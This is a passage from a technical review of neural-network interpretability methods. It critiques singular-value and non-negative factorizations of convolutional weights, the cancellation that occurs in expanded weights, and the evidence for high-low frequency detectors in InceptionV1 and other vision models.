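Praggastis and colleagues first tried this on a small network for handwritten digits, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They used 50 test images of each digit and set the threshold for the second convolutional layer at the 85% quantile. Ten singular vectors were significant for at least one digit, and they fell into four groups. One group was significant for all ten digits. Another contained two vectors that both responded to large black areas, and one of these responded more strongly where the black was just to the left of a white stroke. A third group contained a single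 vector, and the images it responded to most strongly had more white and only narrow bands of black. They conclude that this part of the hierarchy separates images partly by how much of them is background. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain much about how the network tells digits apart.

They also note that the layer slightly enhances one of the black-area patterns, with a gain of 1.41, and slightly suppresses the other, with a gain of 0.9. That reading is doubtful because the overall scale of a layer's weights is arbitrary in a ReLU network without normalization, so the gain of 0.9 could as easily be 1.8. A gain of one therefore doesn't mark the boundary between suppressing and enhancing a pattern, though gains can still be compared within a layer.

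The examples from VGG-16 are less precise. In the seventh convolutional layer of a version trained on CIFAR-10, the optimized images for vectors linked to living things had softer edges than those for vectors linked to vehicles. In the eleventh layer of a version trained on ImageNet, the researchers picked a vector that was significant for two photographs of dogs and marked the regions of each photograph that most resembled the vector's optimized image.

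The most practical example is *DeepDataProfiler* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a project report that applies the method to nuclear forensics. A 34-layer ResNet classified electron microscope images of uranium oxides by how the oxides had been made. One singular vector distinguished a particular production route, but its signal was strongest in the empty space around the material. Forensic researchers had already suspected that this space could be a clue. The report warns that the clue would fail on real-world samples, which are likely to be more dispersed. If that is right, the method found a shortcut that accuracy on similar images would not reveal, but the report doesn't test this on dispersed samples.

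### The problem with averaging

Averaging over patches causes trouble for this procedure. Praggastis and colleagues acknowledge that the average loses information about how concentrated a signal is. In fact it loses nearly all of the spatial pattern. Write $v_k(p,c)$ for the entry of the input direction at position $p$ and channel $c$, and $\bar x_c$ for the average activation of channel $c$ over the image. The signal is a linear function of the patch, so, averaging over the $N$ patches,

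$$\frac1N\sum_q g_k\sum_{p,c}v_k(p,c)\,x_c(q+p)\;\approx\;g_k\sum_c\Big(\sum_p v_k(p,c)\Big)\,\bar x_c$$

The two sides differ only because of effects at the edges of the image. The average signal depends on how active each channel is and on the sum of that channel's entries in $v_k$, but hardly at all on how those entries are arranged. In the made-up layer, $v_2$ compares texture on the left of a patch with texture on the right. Almost every place in the image is on the left of one patch and on the right of another, so the average signal is close to zero for any image. The procedure would therefore never link $v_2$ to a class, even if the network relied on it.

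The optimized images have the same problem, because they maximize the sum of the signals over all patches. Praggastis and colleagues caution that summing could "smear" the signal across the image. Using the largest signal in an image, or the average of the squared signals, would keep the spatial pattern. Their maps of individual patches don't have this problem, so the observation about black to the left of white is better supported than the links between vectors and classes.

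### Evidence about what the components do

The study includes no human ratings of the optimized images and no experiment that removes a component. Brown, one of its co-authors, wrote in an online comment that singular directions were "at times more interpretable" than single neurons, but called this a qualitative impression. A causal test would be easy to run by replacing $F$ with $F-g_ku_kv_k^{\top}$, which removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. If the hypergraph is right, accuracy should fall most on the classes linked to that component.

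In *Singular Value Representation*, Meller and Berkouk (2023) similarly removed all the lower-gain components from a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits with 94% accuracy. Accuracy fluctuated by only about one percentage point. This suggests that the network didn't need those components, but not that each remaining component has a separate meaning.

They also used the same matrix $F$ for convolutional layers, and mainly studied how components in successive layers connect. In pretrained VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, the components with the highest gains formed a chain across several layers. Maps of these components' signals on photographs highlighted the outline of the central object. To check this, they compared the maps with the output of a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. In the sixth layer of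 VGG-16, the top component's map was clearly more similar to the Sobel output than the maps of the other 99 components they examined, and other layers gave similar results. This is one of the few claims about what a singular vector of convolutional weights responds to that is backed by measurement.

Brown describes the top components of several VGG-16 layers differently, as resembling fur or hair texture. The two accounts may well be compatible. Fur has fine contrast everywhere, so optimizing an image for total signal could fill it with fur, while in an ordinary photograph the same component would be most active along outlines. In either case, the component responds to something that many classes share. Brown adds that the top direction is systematically less interpretable than others, which casts some doubt on the claim by Praggastis and colleagues that the features with the largest gains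 are the most important. *SpecXAI* (2023), which describes a related method for AlexNet and VGG-11, also cautions that the order of singular vectors need not reflect how much they contribute to the output.

### Directions at right angles

SVD requires the input directions to be at right angles, but a network's features need not be. In the made-up layer, suppose the two features are the patterns the neurons detect, (2, 1) and (1, 2). These point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8. SVD can't return both, so it gives their sum and their difference. These describe the weights exactly, but a reader would conclude that the layer detects overall texture and a left-right contrast rather than the two patterns.

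According to the superposition hypothesis, this situation is common. As *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) summarizes it, a network's activation space has several interpretable directions that are not at right angles. Superposition also allows a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, but a layer with 64 neurons has at most 64 singular vectors with non-zero gains. If such a layer responds to 200 features, some of its singular vectors must mix them.

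Praggastis and colleagues regard the right angles between singular vectors as an advantage, because they let researchers describe the layer's effect on any patch as a sum of separate stretches. They also argue that researchers should first find out what is important to the network and only then look for human concepts that match. In response to earlier evidence that directions close to single neurons are more meaningful than random ones, they point out that singular vectors are not random, since training shapes them. These arguments show that the method describes the linear map, but not that features are at right angles, so the singular vectors may or may not match the features.

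Nearly equal gains make the individual vectors unreliable as well. When two gains are exactly equal, any rotation of the two directions is an equally valid SVD. Praggastis and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, and say that it hasn't in practice. But near-ties are also a problem. Consider a layer with gains of 1.01 and 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&1\end{pmatrix}$$

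Changing two weights by 0.01 turns both input directions by about 32 degrees. In a layer with 512 singular values, many may be close together. Anyone who interprets a single vector from the middle of the list should check how far its singular value is from the neighbouring ones, or treat vectors with similar singular values as spanning one subspace.

### The arbitrary sign

Even when all the gains are different, SVD doesn't fix the sign of $v_k$, because reversing both $v_k$ and $u_k$ leaves the weights unchanged. The sign depends on the software, and reversing it reverses every signal along $v_k$. If the images of a class have an average signal of −2 along some vector and the threshold is 1, the procedure doesn't link the vector to the class. With the opposite sign, the average signal would be 2, and the procedure would link them. The sign can also change the groups, the hierarchy and the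 optimized images. Optimizing an image for $-v_k$ produces the opposite of the pattern for $v_k$, so an image for only one sign shows half of what the component does.

Praggastis and colleagues discuss other ways in which SVD isn't unique, but not the arbitrary signs. In a footnote, they say that they considered both positive and negative correlations, found the positive ones most informative, and left the negative ones for future work. Because the signs are arbitrary, one would expect the two to be about equally informative over many vectors, so this finding is hard to explain. A positive signal also doesn't imply excitation. In the made-up layer, a positive signal along $v_2$ raises the first neuron and lowers the second, and a negative signal does the reverse.

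One remedy is to treat $v_k$ and $-v_k$ as separate nodes, each with its own classes and optimized image. Another is to choose the sign by a fixed rule, such as making the average signal over the dataset positive. This makes the result reproducible but still ignores images with a strong negative signal. Meller and Berkouk avoid the problem by squaring the overlaps between components, and Beaglehole and colleagues avoid it by using $F^{\top}F$, which is the same for both signs. Neither approach distinguishes a pattern from its opposite, so a researcher who wants to know what a component detects still has to examine both signs.

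## Factoring connections that span several layers

Bottleneck layers, such as the one in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, often make a neuron's direct weights the wrong ones to factor. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published show how much the number of channels shrinks in different branches:

| Branch | Input channels | Bottleneck channels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a, 3×3 | 192 | 96 | 2× |
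| mixed3a, 5×5 | 192 | 16 | 12× |
| mixed3b, 3×3 | 256 | 128 | 2× |
| mixed3b, 5×5 | 256 | 32 | 8× |
| mixed4a, 5×5 | 480 | 16 | 30× |

The 5×5 branch of mixed4a compresses 480 input channels to 16 before its 5×5 convolution. Factoring the 5×5 weights directly would give channel factors that mix these 16 channels, most of which probably have several meanings. Szegedy and colleagues, who designed the network, similarly thought compressed information was harder to model, so they compressed signals only where large kernels would otherwise require too much computation.

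### Multiplying through the layers

Expanded weights skip the intermediate channels. Suppose one convolutional layer takes input channels $c$ to middle channels $m$, with weights $W^{(1)}_{r,c,m}$ at kernel position $r$. The next layer takes the middle channels to neurons $o$, with weights $W^{(2)}_{p,m,o}$ at kernel position $p$. Without the biases and the ReLUs, the output is

$$y_o(q)=\sum_{p,m}W^{(2)}_{p,m,o}\sum_{r,c}W^{(1)}_{r,c,m}\,x_c(q+p+r)=\sum_{t,c}E_{t,c,o}\,x_c(q+t)$$

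$$\text{where}\qquad E_{t,c,o}=\sum_m\;\sum_{p+r=t}W^{(2)}_{p,m,o}\,W^{(1)}_{r,c,m}$$

The expanded weight $E_{t,c,o}$ is the sum, over all paths from input channel $c$ at offset $t$ to neuron $o$, of the product of the two weights along each path. Two 3×3 kernels give a 5×5 map, and two 5×5 kernels give a 9×9 map. If the first layer is a 1×1 bottleneck, $r$ can only be zero, and the map is the same size as the second kernel. $E$ has the same four indices as an ordinary weight tensor, so the same unfoldings and factorizations apply to it.

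*Visualizing Weights* recommends computing expanded weights as gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. For a linear function, it is just the input's coefficient:

$$\frac{\partial y_o(q)}{\partial x_c(q+t)}=E_{t,c,o}$$

The researcher makes a copy of the network without its non-linear steps, picks one neuron at a position away from the edge of the image, and computes the gradient of its output with respect to the earlier layer. This gives the weights for every input channel and offset at once. Any image works, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, so the researcher doesn't need to know where an unfamiliar model stores its weights.

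A ReLU is easy to remove, but other steps need a linear replacement. For example, InceptionV1 has a max-pooling step between conv2d2 and mixed3a that keeps only the largest value in each small window and halves the resolution. Averaging each window instead is linear, but it blurs the resulting map.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that removing the non-linearities is "not a great approximation" of the model's behavior, but argues that the result is a guide to counterfactual influence, meaning the effect that the intermediate neurons would have had on later layers if they had fired.

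### Absence of colour in mixed3b 208

Neuron 208 of mixed3b detects black-and-white centres. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a are neurons that compare black-and-white areas with coloured ones. Their combined effect is hard to describe simply because each input is itself a contrast with its own orientation. *Visualizing Weights* therefore expands the weights back to conv2d2 and factors them, arranging the eighteen strongest channels into two groups. The combined effect is much simpler at that level, and shows that the neuron responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

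A made-up example with one row of positions and one channel that measures colour shows how this can happen. Neuron A responds to colour on its left and grey on its right, with weights (1, 0, −1). Neuron B is its mirror image, with weights (−1, 0, 1). A third neuron adds A's output from one position left of centre to B's output from one position right of centre. Over the five positions involved, its expanded weights are

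$$(1,0,-1,0,0)+(0,0,-1,0,1)=(1,0,-2,0,1)$$

Colour in the centre inhibits the third neuron, and colour on either side excites it. If several colour channels have maps of roughly this shape, a factorization can group them into one component, with a channel factor for colour in general and a spatial factor for the centre and its surroundings.

Ignoring the ReLUs changes little here. If colour is either present (1) or absent (0) at each of the three positions with non-zero weights, the expanded weights followed by the third neuron's own ReLU give exactly the same output as the full calculation for all eight possible inputs. The real neuron has many more inputs, and *Visualizing Weights* doesn't compare its activations with those predicted from the expanded weights. The description of mixed3b 208 is based on reading the maps of the eighteen strongest of the 192 channels in conv2d2.

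Expanding across more layers often produces smooth shapes that *Visualizing Weights* compares to electron orbitals. Its example is the map from neuron 268 of mixed3b back to conv2d1, whose smoothness it describes as typical. The article suggests this hints at rich spatial structure across layers, but leaves its interpretation open. Some of the pattern may come from the calculation. With two 3×3 kernels, nine pairs of kernel positions contribute to the centre of the expanded map and only one pair to each corner, so even random weights would usually give larger values in the middle. If the researchers replaced max pooling with averaging, that would also smooth the map. Expanding the weights of an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the smoothness comes from training.

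### Cancellation at mixed3b 345

Neuron 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries between objects. One of its cues is a change between fine texture and smoothness. High-low frequency detectors for both directions of change excite it strongly, so it responds whether the texture is on the left or the right.

The same made-up neurons can illustrate this, with the input channel now measuring fine texture instead of colour. A responds to texture on the left, and B responds to texture on the right. A boundary detector adds their outputs from the same place, so its expanded weights are

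$$(1,0,-1)+(-1,0,1)=(0,0,0)$$

According to these weights, texture has no influence on the boundary detector. With the ReLUs in place, it has plenty:

| Texture (left, right) | A | B | Boundary detector | Prediction from expanded weights | Actual gradient (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | (1, −1) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

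(The last gradient treats a ReLU with an input of exactly zero as off.) The prediction is right only for the uniform image, which is the one the boundary detector ignores. *Visualizing Weights* shows the same effect with channel 89 of conv2d2, which strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b 345, but whose influence is lost in the expanded weights.

To see what goes wrong, write the gradient with the ReLUs between the layers left in:

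$$\frac{\partial y_o(q)}{\partial x_c(q+t)}=\sum_m\;\sum_{p+r=t}W^{(2)}_{p,m,o}\;g_m(q+p)\;W^{(1)}_{r,c,m}$$

Here $y_o$ is the neuron's value before its own ReLU, and $g_m$ is 1 where middle neuron $m$ is active and 0 where it isn't. Expanded weights set every $g_m$ to 1, which assumes that all the middle neurons are active at once. In the example, A and B are never active together, so the expanded weights describe a state that no image can produce.

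The problem probably affects many neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from these detectors, and eight of them help detect boundaries. It also reports that later neurons often respond roughly the same way whichever side has the fine texture. Expanding past mixed3a can therefore hide the main use of high-low frequency detectors. The same problem occurs earlier in the network, where some conv2d1 neurons respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. These neurons combine opposite edge filters from conv2d0, so their expanded weights to the pixels can largely cancel.

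A factorization of the expanded weights can't recover connections that have cancelled. It will fit whatever remains, such as the neuron's connections to edge and colour channels, and may explain a large share of the squared weight while leaving out texture. Real weights rarely cancel exactly. If the left-hand paths in the example contributed 1 and −0.9, the expanded weight would be 0.1, and a reader might conclude that texture on the left slightly excites the neuron.

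Factoring the direct weights from mixed3a avoids the cancellation, but one-sided NMF then puts the detectors for opposite directions into one component, because both kinds excite mixed3b 345 in the same places. *Visualizing Weights* warns that such a component is hard to analyze. The component's channel factor correctly shows that the neuron uses both kinds of detector, but expanding that factor back another layer reintroduces the cancellation.

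### Gradients with the ReLUs left in

*Visualizing Weights* suggests three ways to study such cases and leaves the details to a future article, which doesn't seem to have appeared.

One suggestion is to find the largest gradient that any image can produce between two neurons. In the example, the expanded weight for texture on the left is 0, but the largest gradient is 1, which occurs when A is active and B isn't. The sum of all the positive paths gives an upper limit, but the true maximum can be lower, because an image that activates all the neurons on the positive paths may also activate some on the negative ones. Finding the maximum requires a search over images. The image it finds may look nothing like a photograph, so a large maximum shows that a connection can matter, but not that it often does.

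Adding up positive and negative paths separately is an alternative that takes less computation. For texture on the left, this gives 1 and −1 instead of 0, so the reader can at least see the cancellation.

The gradient on a particular image is easy to compute, since it only requires leaving the ReLUs in. For the image (3, 0), it correctly gives (1, −1). Its disadvantage is that it depends on the image, unlike the weights, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls the most natural parts of a global description of a network.

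The most ambitious suggestion is to compute the gradient for many images and factor the results. Averaging the gradients doesn't help, because if half the images have texture on the left and half on the right, the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is zero again. If each image's gradient instead becomes one row of a table, SVD would find a single component, (1, −1), which is positive for some images and negative for others. One-sided NMF with a non-negative amount for each image would need two components, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which here correspond to the two kinds of boundary. On a real network, the choice of images would matter, because the components can't show a case that never occurs in those images.

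No published study appears to have applied any of these ideas to mixed3b 345. Beaglehole and colleagues came close to factoring gradients, since the main directions of their gradient matrix are the singular vectors of a table of gradients. But they used gradients of the network's final output, not of a hidden neuron, and didn't try to list separate cases.

Hough, Liu and Ryan (2021), in *clip enrichment circuits*, used expanded weights without any of these corrections. They studied the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and ranked units by the magnitude of their expanded weights to a later unit. For a unit that detects woolly hats, the strongest positive connections came from units for domes and for clothes racks or aisles, and the strongest negative from units for sombreros and boots. They suggest that the dome unit helps the hat unit detect roundness. This is a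 reasonable guess, but the ranking would miss any unit whose paths to the later unit cancel out.

Hough and colleagues also show why a large weight may have little effect. CLIP's image network has shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output. The researchers measured the input to each channel in the final layer, using that channel's feature visualization. For about 86% of the channels, over 90% of the input came through the shortcut, so strong weights inside the last block often had little effect on the result. The researchers were unsure how reliable this measurement was and wanted to repeat it on photographs.

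Other researchers test connections by running the network. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes removing the activation pattern most closely related to a feature, finding the pattern in the next layer that changes most, and matching it to a feature there. Applied across two layers, this test would reveal the connection that the cancellation hides. On the image (3, 0), removing all texture lowers the boundary detector's output from 3 to 0, even though the expanded weights are zero. But the result, like a gradient on a single image, holds only for the images tested.

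Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed gradient methods further in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, building a system that traces circuits between individual neurons in language models. A similar system for InceptionV1 could use photographs of boundaries in both directions to check whether texture on either side drives mixed3b 345.

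## High and low frequency factors: the most fully studied case

The texture detectors that feed mixed3b 345 are the best-documented example of weight factorization. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, published in January 2021, describes fifteen of them among the 256 neurons of mixed3a. Each one responds to fine texture on one side of its window and a smooth area on the other. Spatial frequency measures how quickly an image alternates between light and dark, so fine texture has a high frequency and a smooth area has a low one. The researchers hadn't expected such neurons, whereas curve detectors were less of a surprise because neuroscientists had already found them in animals.

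### Evidence for what the detectors do

The researchers used three kinds of images to find out what the neurons respond to, starting with feature visualizations, which all had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. For neuron 136 they also optimized several images together, rewarding differences among them, and all of these images kept the contrast in frequency. If the neuron responded just as strongly to something unrelated, one of the images would probably have shown it, though this method can miss things that excite a neuron more weakly.

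They then collected the training photographs that activated neuron 136 most. Many show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others show a contrast unrelated to focus, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The detectors can respond to a change in frequency where no object ends, so the researchers distinguish them from boundary detectors.

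Finally, they drew synthetic images whose two halves differed in spatial frequency, then rotated them and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered the full circle. The detectors need all 360 degrees because swapping the two sides gives a different image, whereas a line looks the same after half a turn. This test is the most informative of the three because feature visualizations and top photographs show only what activates a neuron most, while the synthetic images also show where it stops responding.

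### Two ways to build a directional detector

A neuron that prefers texture on the left could get this preference from its inputs or from the way it arranges them. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) provides terms for the difference. A neuron is invariant to rotation if turning the image leaves its response unchanged. A family of neurons is equivariant if turning the image has the same effect as switching from one member of the family to another. The high-low frequency detectors are, at least approximately, an equivariant family. The question is whether their inputs are invariant or already have a direction.

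Each curve detector is excited by earlier curve detectors of the same orientation. If high-low frequency detectors worked this way, a detector for texture on the left and one for texture at the top would rely on different input channels. If their inputs were instead invariant to orientation, both would use the same channels, and only the spatial maps would rotate.

The weights tend to be larger for invariant inputs. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows the weight maps from eight conv2d2 neurons to detectors 110, 136 and 112. For each detector, the eight neurons fall into the same two groups, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones. Within a group, the maps to a given detector look alike, and they rotate from one detector to the next. This is the main finding about the circuit, and it doesn't require factorization, though it does depend on the choice of channels, since these eight of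 conv2d2's 192 neurons have some of the strongest weights.

### The two factors

Factorization extends the comparison to all 192 channels. The researchers applied one-sided NMF with two components to the expanded weights from conv2d2 to six of the detectors. They did the same with the expanded weights from conv2d1, one layer further back.

The researchers had already seen two groups of channels, and a fit with two components returns two factors whatever the weights are, so the number of factors is not a result. The fit could still have shown that the groups were an accident of the channels on display, if the channel factors had been mixtures with no common theme. Instead, feature visualization shows a generic fine pattern for one factor and a generic smooth pattern for the other. The researchers named them the HF-factor and the LF-factor.

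A feature visualization might reflect one particular fine pattern and not fine patterns in general. To check this, the researchers treated each factor as a neuron, computing its weighted sum of channels on synthetic images that each contained a single frequency, at various frequencies and rotations. Both factors' responses depended on the frequency but changed little with rotation. Averaged over all rotations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones.

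The evidence on frequency is good, but the evidence on rotation is weaker than it looks. The researchers built each pattern from perpendicular cosine waves. If the two waves are equally strong and have the same wavelength, the pattern looks the same after a quarter turn. A factor that responded only to vertical stripes would then react equally at 0 and 90 degrees, because the pattern contains vertical stripes in both positions. It would still react differently at 45 degrees, so the test provides some evidence. Images with a single set of stripes would be a stricter test.

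"High frequency" is a good label for the HF-factor but not a complete description, because bright greens and magentas also lightly activate it. They do the same to some of its channels, such as conv2d2 123. The researchers suggest this colour response could explain why the detectors' visualizations show only greens and magentas on the high-frequency side.

### How the factors produce a direction

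The spatial factors supply the direction. For every detector, the LF-factor excites where the HF-factor inhibits, and the other way round. Write $z_H$ and $z_L$ for the amounts of the two factors at each place in the image, and $s_o$ for the HF-factor's spatial map in detector $o$. If the LF-factor's map is exactly $-s_o$, the detector computes

$$y_o(q)\approx \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_o+\sum_p s_o(p)\,\big[z_H(q+p)-z_L(q+p)\big]\Big)$$

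The difference in brackets measures how fine the texture is at one place and carries no information about direction. The map compares this difference on the two sides of the kernel.

The researchers noticed that the columns of weights tend to follow a 1-2-1 pattern, like those of a Sobel filter. A made-up detector for texture on the left could therefore have the map

$$s=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

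Turning this map by a quarter turn gives a detector for texture at the top. Suppose that $z_H-z_L$ is 1 where the image is textured, −1 where it is smooth and 0 along the boundary between them. With a bias of zero, the two detectors give these outputs:

| Where the texture is | Left detector | Top detector |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 0 |
| Upper left | 6 | 6 |
| Top | 0 | 8 |
| Right | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 |

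Both detectors receive the same two directionless inputs, yet each responds to a range of directions around its preferred one. As the last row shows, the maps need negative weights because without them, texture everywhere would excite the left detector as much as texture on the left alone. These detectors compare the fineness of texture on two sides, much as a Sobel filter compares brightness to find edges.

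The same arrangement works for other pairs of features. Olah and colleagues describe neurons that compare black-and-white areas with coloured ones. These neurons are built from a generic colour factor and a black-and-white factor whose maps rotate in the same way.

### An input that already has a direction

One input channel, neuron 181 of conv2d2, doesn't fit this account. It seems to detect contrasts in texture and already has a spatial structure. If detector 70 of mixed3a used that structure, the map between them should be a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the boundary lies. The actual map looks like that of any other channel in the HF-factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The researchers guess that neuron 181 responds more strongly to high-frequency patterns, so it can serve as a high-frequency detector despite its structure.

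The example shows that a channel can fit the HF-factor's spatial pattern well without simply detecting high frequencies. Finding out what a channel responds to requires testing it on images, because the weights show only how a detector uses it. The orientation preferences of individual channels can also cancel in the weighted sum, so the tuning test on the whole factor doesn't show that each channel in it is invariant to orientation.

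It is unclear how common such exceptions are. *Visualizing Weights* claims that two factors in different patterns explain many of these detectors to a significant extent, but neither article gives the share of squared weight that the two components explain. A share for each channel would be more useful than a total, because a few channels with large weights can dominate the total and hide other channels that fit badly.

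There is also no published ablation, an experiment that removes part of a network to see what changes. The made-up detector illustrates what an ablation should do if the description above is right. If each factor equals 1 in its own kind of area, 0 in the other kind and one half along the boundary, removing the HF-factor's component from the weights halves the output for texture on the left, from 8 to 4, and leaves the preferred direction unchanged. If the real detectors lost their preferred direction, or their responses barely changed, the two-factor account would be missing something important.

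The same gap exists one layer later. Judging by the size of the weights, the high-low frequency detectors feed mainly into boundary detectors, but some neurons in mixed3b are also inhibited by them. Neuron 314 detects double boundaries. Its strong positive weights fall where a boundary at a particular angle belongs, and its strong negative weights fall where the object should continue. The researchers read the inhibition as a check that no boundary is present. This reading is sensible, and switching off the fifteen detectors while showing the network suitable images would test it.

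### One contrast or two factors

The near-perfect opposition between the two spatial factors has an awkward consequence. Let $s_H$ and $s_L$ be the full spatial factors, each containing the maps for all six detectors, and let $a_H$ and $a_L$ be the channel factors. If the LF maps are exact opposites of the HF maps, up to a common scale $\lambda$, then

$$V=s_H a_H^{\top}+s_L a_L^{\top}=s_H\,(a_H-\lambda a_L)^{\top}$$

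The right-hand side is a single component, so the weights would have rank one, like those of the toy neuron that illustrated the drawback of the sign constraint. They would contain one contrast, fine texture minus smoothness. The factorization would split this contrast into two factors only because it does not allow negative channel numbers.

This matters even though real weights are not exact opposites. Suppose the two components are equally large, share no channels and have spatial factors with a cosine of −0.9. A single SVD component then explains 95% of their combined squared weight, while a single one-sided component explains only half. The published maps look very close to symmetric, but the article does not report their cosine.

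Even if every pair of maps had exactly opposite shapes, the weights could still have rank two, because a single contrast requires the scale $\lambda$ to be the same for all six detectors. If one detector relied mainly on the HF-factor and another mainly on the LF-factor, no single contrast could describe both. The published maps don't show whether the scale is the same, because their weights are normalized to between −1 and 1. Comparing the first two singular values of the stacked matrix would show whether one contrast is enough, and takes seconds on a laptop.

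It is still reasonable to talk about two factors, because the individual conv2d2 neurons fall into two groups by what they respond to, and their activations are never negative. The tuning test also supports this. One-sided NMF can blend opposite components without changing the fit, but heavily blended factors would each respond to both high and low frequencies. The published factors respond to opposite ends of the range, which suggests that the algorithm found a fairly clean split. The split is a useful description of the detectors' inputs, but it may or may not correspond to two separate steps in the network.

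### The bottleneck objection

The obvious place to look for such steps is the bottleneck between conv2d2 and the detectors. The detectors belong to the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, which narrows 192 channels to 96 before applying its 3×3 kernels. The branch therefore already has the form of the factorization, which the researchers acknowledge may be part of why the two factors are so clear. A sceptic could go further and argue that the factorization only recovers a structure the designers built in.

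The sizes of the layers make that stronger claim unlikely. Six neurons with 3×3 kernels give a matrix with 54 rows, so its rank can't exceed 54. A bottleneck with 96 channels can produce any such matrix, so it doesn't force these weights to be simple. It wouldn't make random weights look simple either. If both steps had independent, normally distributed weights, the best two components would explain less than 15% of the six neurons' squared weight on average, compared with about 8% without a bottleneck. The bottleneck could still lead to simpler weights through training, since a network with a narrow layer may learn to share a few channels among many neurons.

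The researchers' reply is that they found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck. They looked for single neurons that behave like the detectors in some networks and factored the weights in others, and the two lists differ slightly:

| Network | Layer with similar single neurons | Depth in network | Weights factored into HF and LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | From conv2d2 and conv2d1 to mixed3a |
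| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | From conv1_1 to Conv2D_2 |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | None shown |
| InceptionV3 | None shown | | From Conv2d_3b to Conv2d_4a |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | From B2_U1_conv1 to B2_U1_conv2 |

In each of the three additional factorizations, one factor's visualization is clearly high-frequency and the other's low-frequency. The spatial factors are again close to symmetric.

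Together, AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 are good evidence that the factors are not an artefact of InceptionV1's design. AlexNet is the strongest case, because its second layer takes its input from the first without a 1×1 convolution in between. InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 are weaker cases, because the layer that feeds the detectors is itself a 1×1 convolution. But the researchers factored only the weights after that layer, so the factors can't simply be a rediscovery of it.

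These results are weaker evidence that all these networks use the same mechanism. The researchers asked for the two strongest factors in each network and judged them by their visualizations. The article doesn't show tuning curves for these factors or say how well they fit. The similar depths are also less striking than they seem, because AlexNet has only eight main layers, so moving by one layer changes its figure by more than ten percentage points.

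Training data could be a common cause. Photographs often show a sharp subject against a blurred background, so detecting the difference is useful for any network trained on them. The researchers found candidate detectors for three directions in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes, but they report no factorization for that network. They also expect that someone could construct an artificial dataset that would not produce such detectors.

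Examining the 96 channels of InceptionV1's bottleneck would complement these comparisons. Each channel passes through a ReLU, so it can't carry both positive and negative values of a contrast unless a large bias keeps it above zero. If some channels carry fine texture and others carry smoothness, the network itself makes the same split as NMF, but if the channels carry mixtures, the two factors are only a summary. The weights needed for this check are public, but nobody appears to have published the result.

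### Evidence from other groups

Independent support for the detectors themselves predates the article. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, looked for neurons in AlexNet that prefer blur, following a study of macaque monkeys. They showed the network simple shapes at seven levels of blur. Of the 256 neurons in the second convolutional layer, seven met their strict criterion, and one of these compared blur on two sides of a boundary.

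They realized that their test would miss most neurons of this kind. Blurring a whole shape increases the response on one side of such a neuron's window and decreases it on the other, so the total may hardly change. They therefore examined all 256 neurons by eye, using the patches from a set of about 36 million that most excited and most suppressed each one. By this count, 36 neurons mainly detect boundaries between sharp and blurry areas, and 16 more do so as a secondary function.

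Two details fit the factor account well. Neuron 41 responded most to patches with texture at the upper right and a blurry or blank area at the lower left, and the patches that suppressed it most had the reverse arrangement, as expected from near-opposite spatial maps. Brightness may also play a part, since the preferred patches tended to go from light to dark. Entezari and Bair also saw that textures of many orientations could drive these neurons, which fits an input that ignores orientation. They left the underlying circuits to future work. The factors in AlexNet's second layer are a plausible explanation, although nobody seems to have checked whether the two groups of researchers studied the same neurons.

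Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, later looked for the feature in another network, ResNet-18, using its activations rather than its weights. They collected the photographs that most strongly activate InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and mixed them with random ones. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations, to separate the two sets. The probe worked best at intermediate layers. Accuracy stayed the same when they retrained the network without the 10,000 training images that seemed most important for the feature.

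This agrees with the depths in the table but adds little about the mechanism. The probe's validation set had only 20 images, so a single image changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Konz and colleagues point out that a probe could succeed just by detecting boundaries, so they ran a separate comparison with ordinary object boundaries. Even a perfect probe would show only that the layer contains the information, not that single neurons detect the contrast or build it from two factors.

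No published study appears to have repeated the factorization itself, on the original six detectors or on others.

### A similar division in mouse visual cortex

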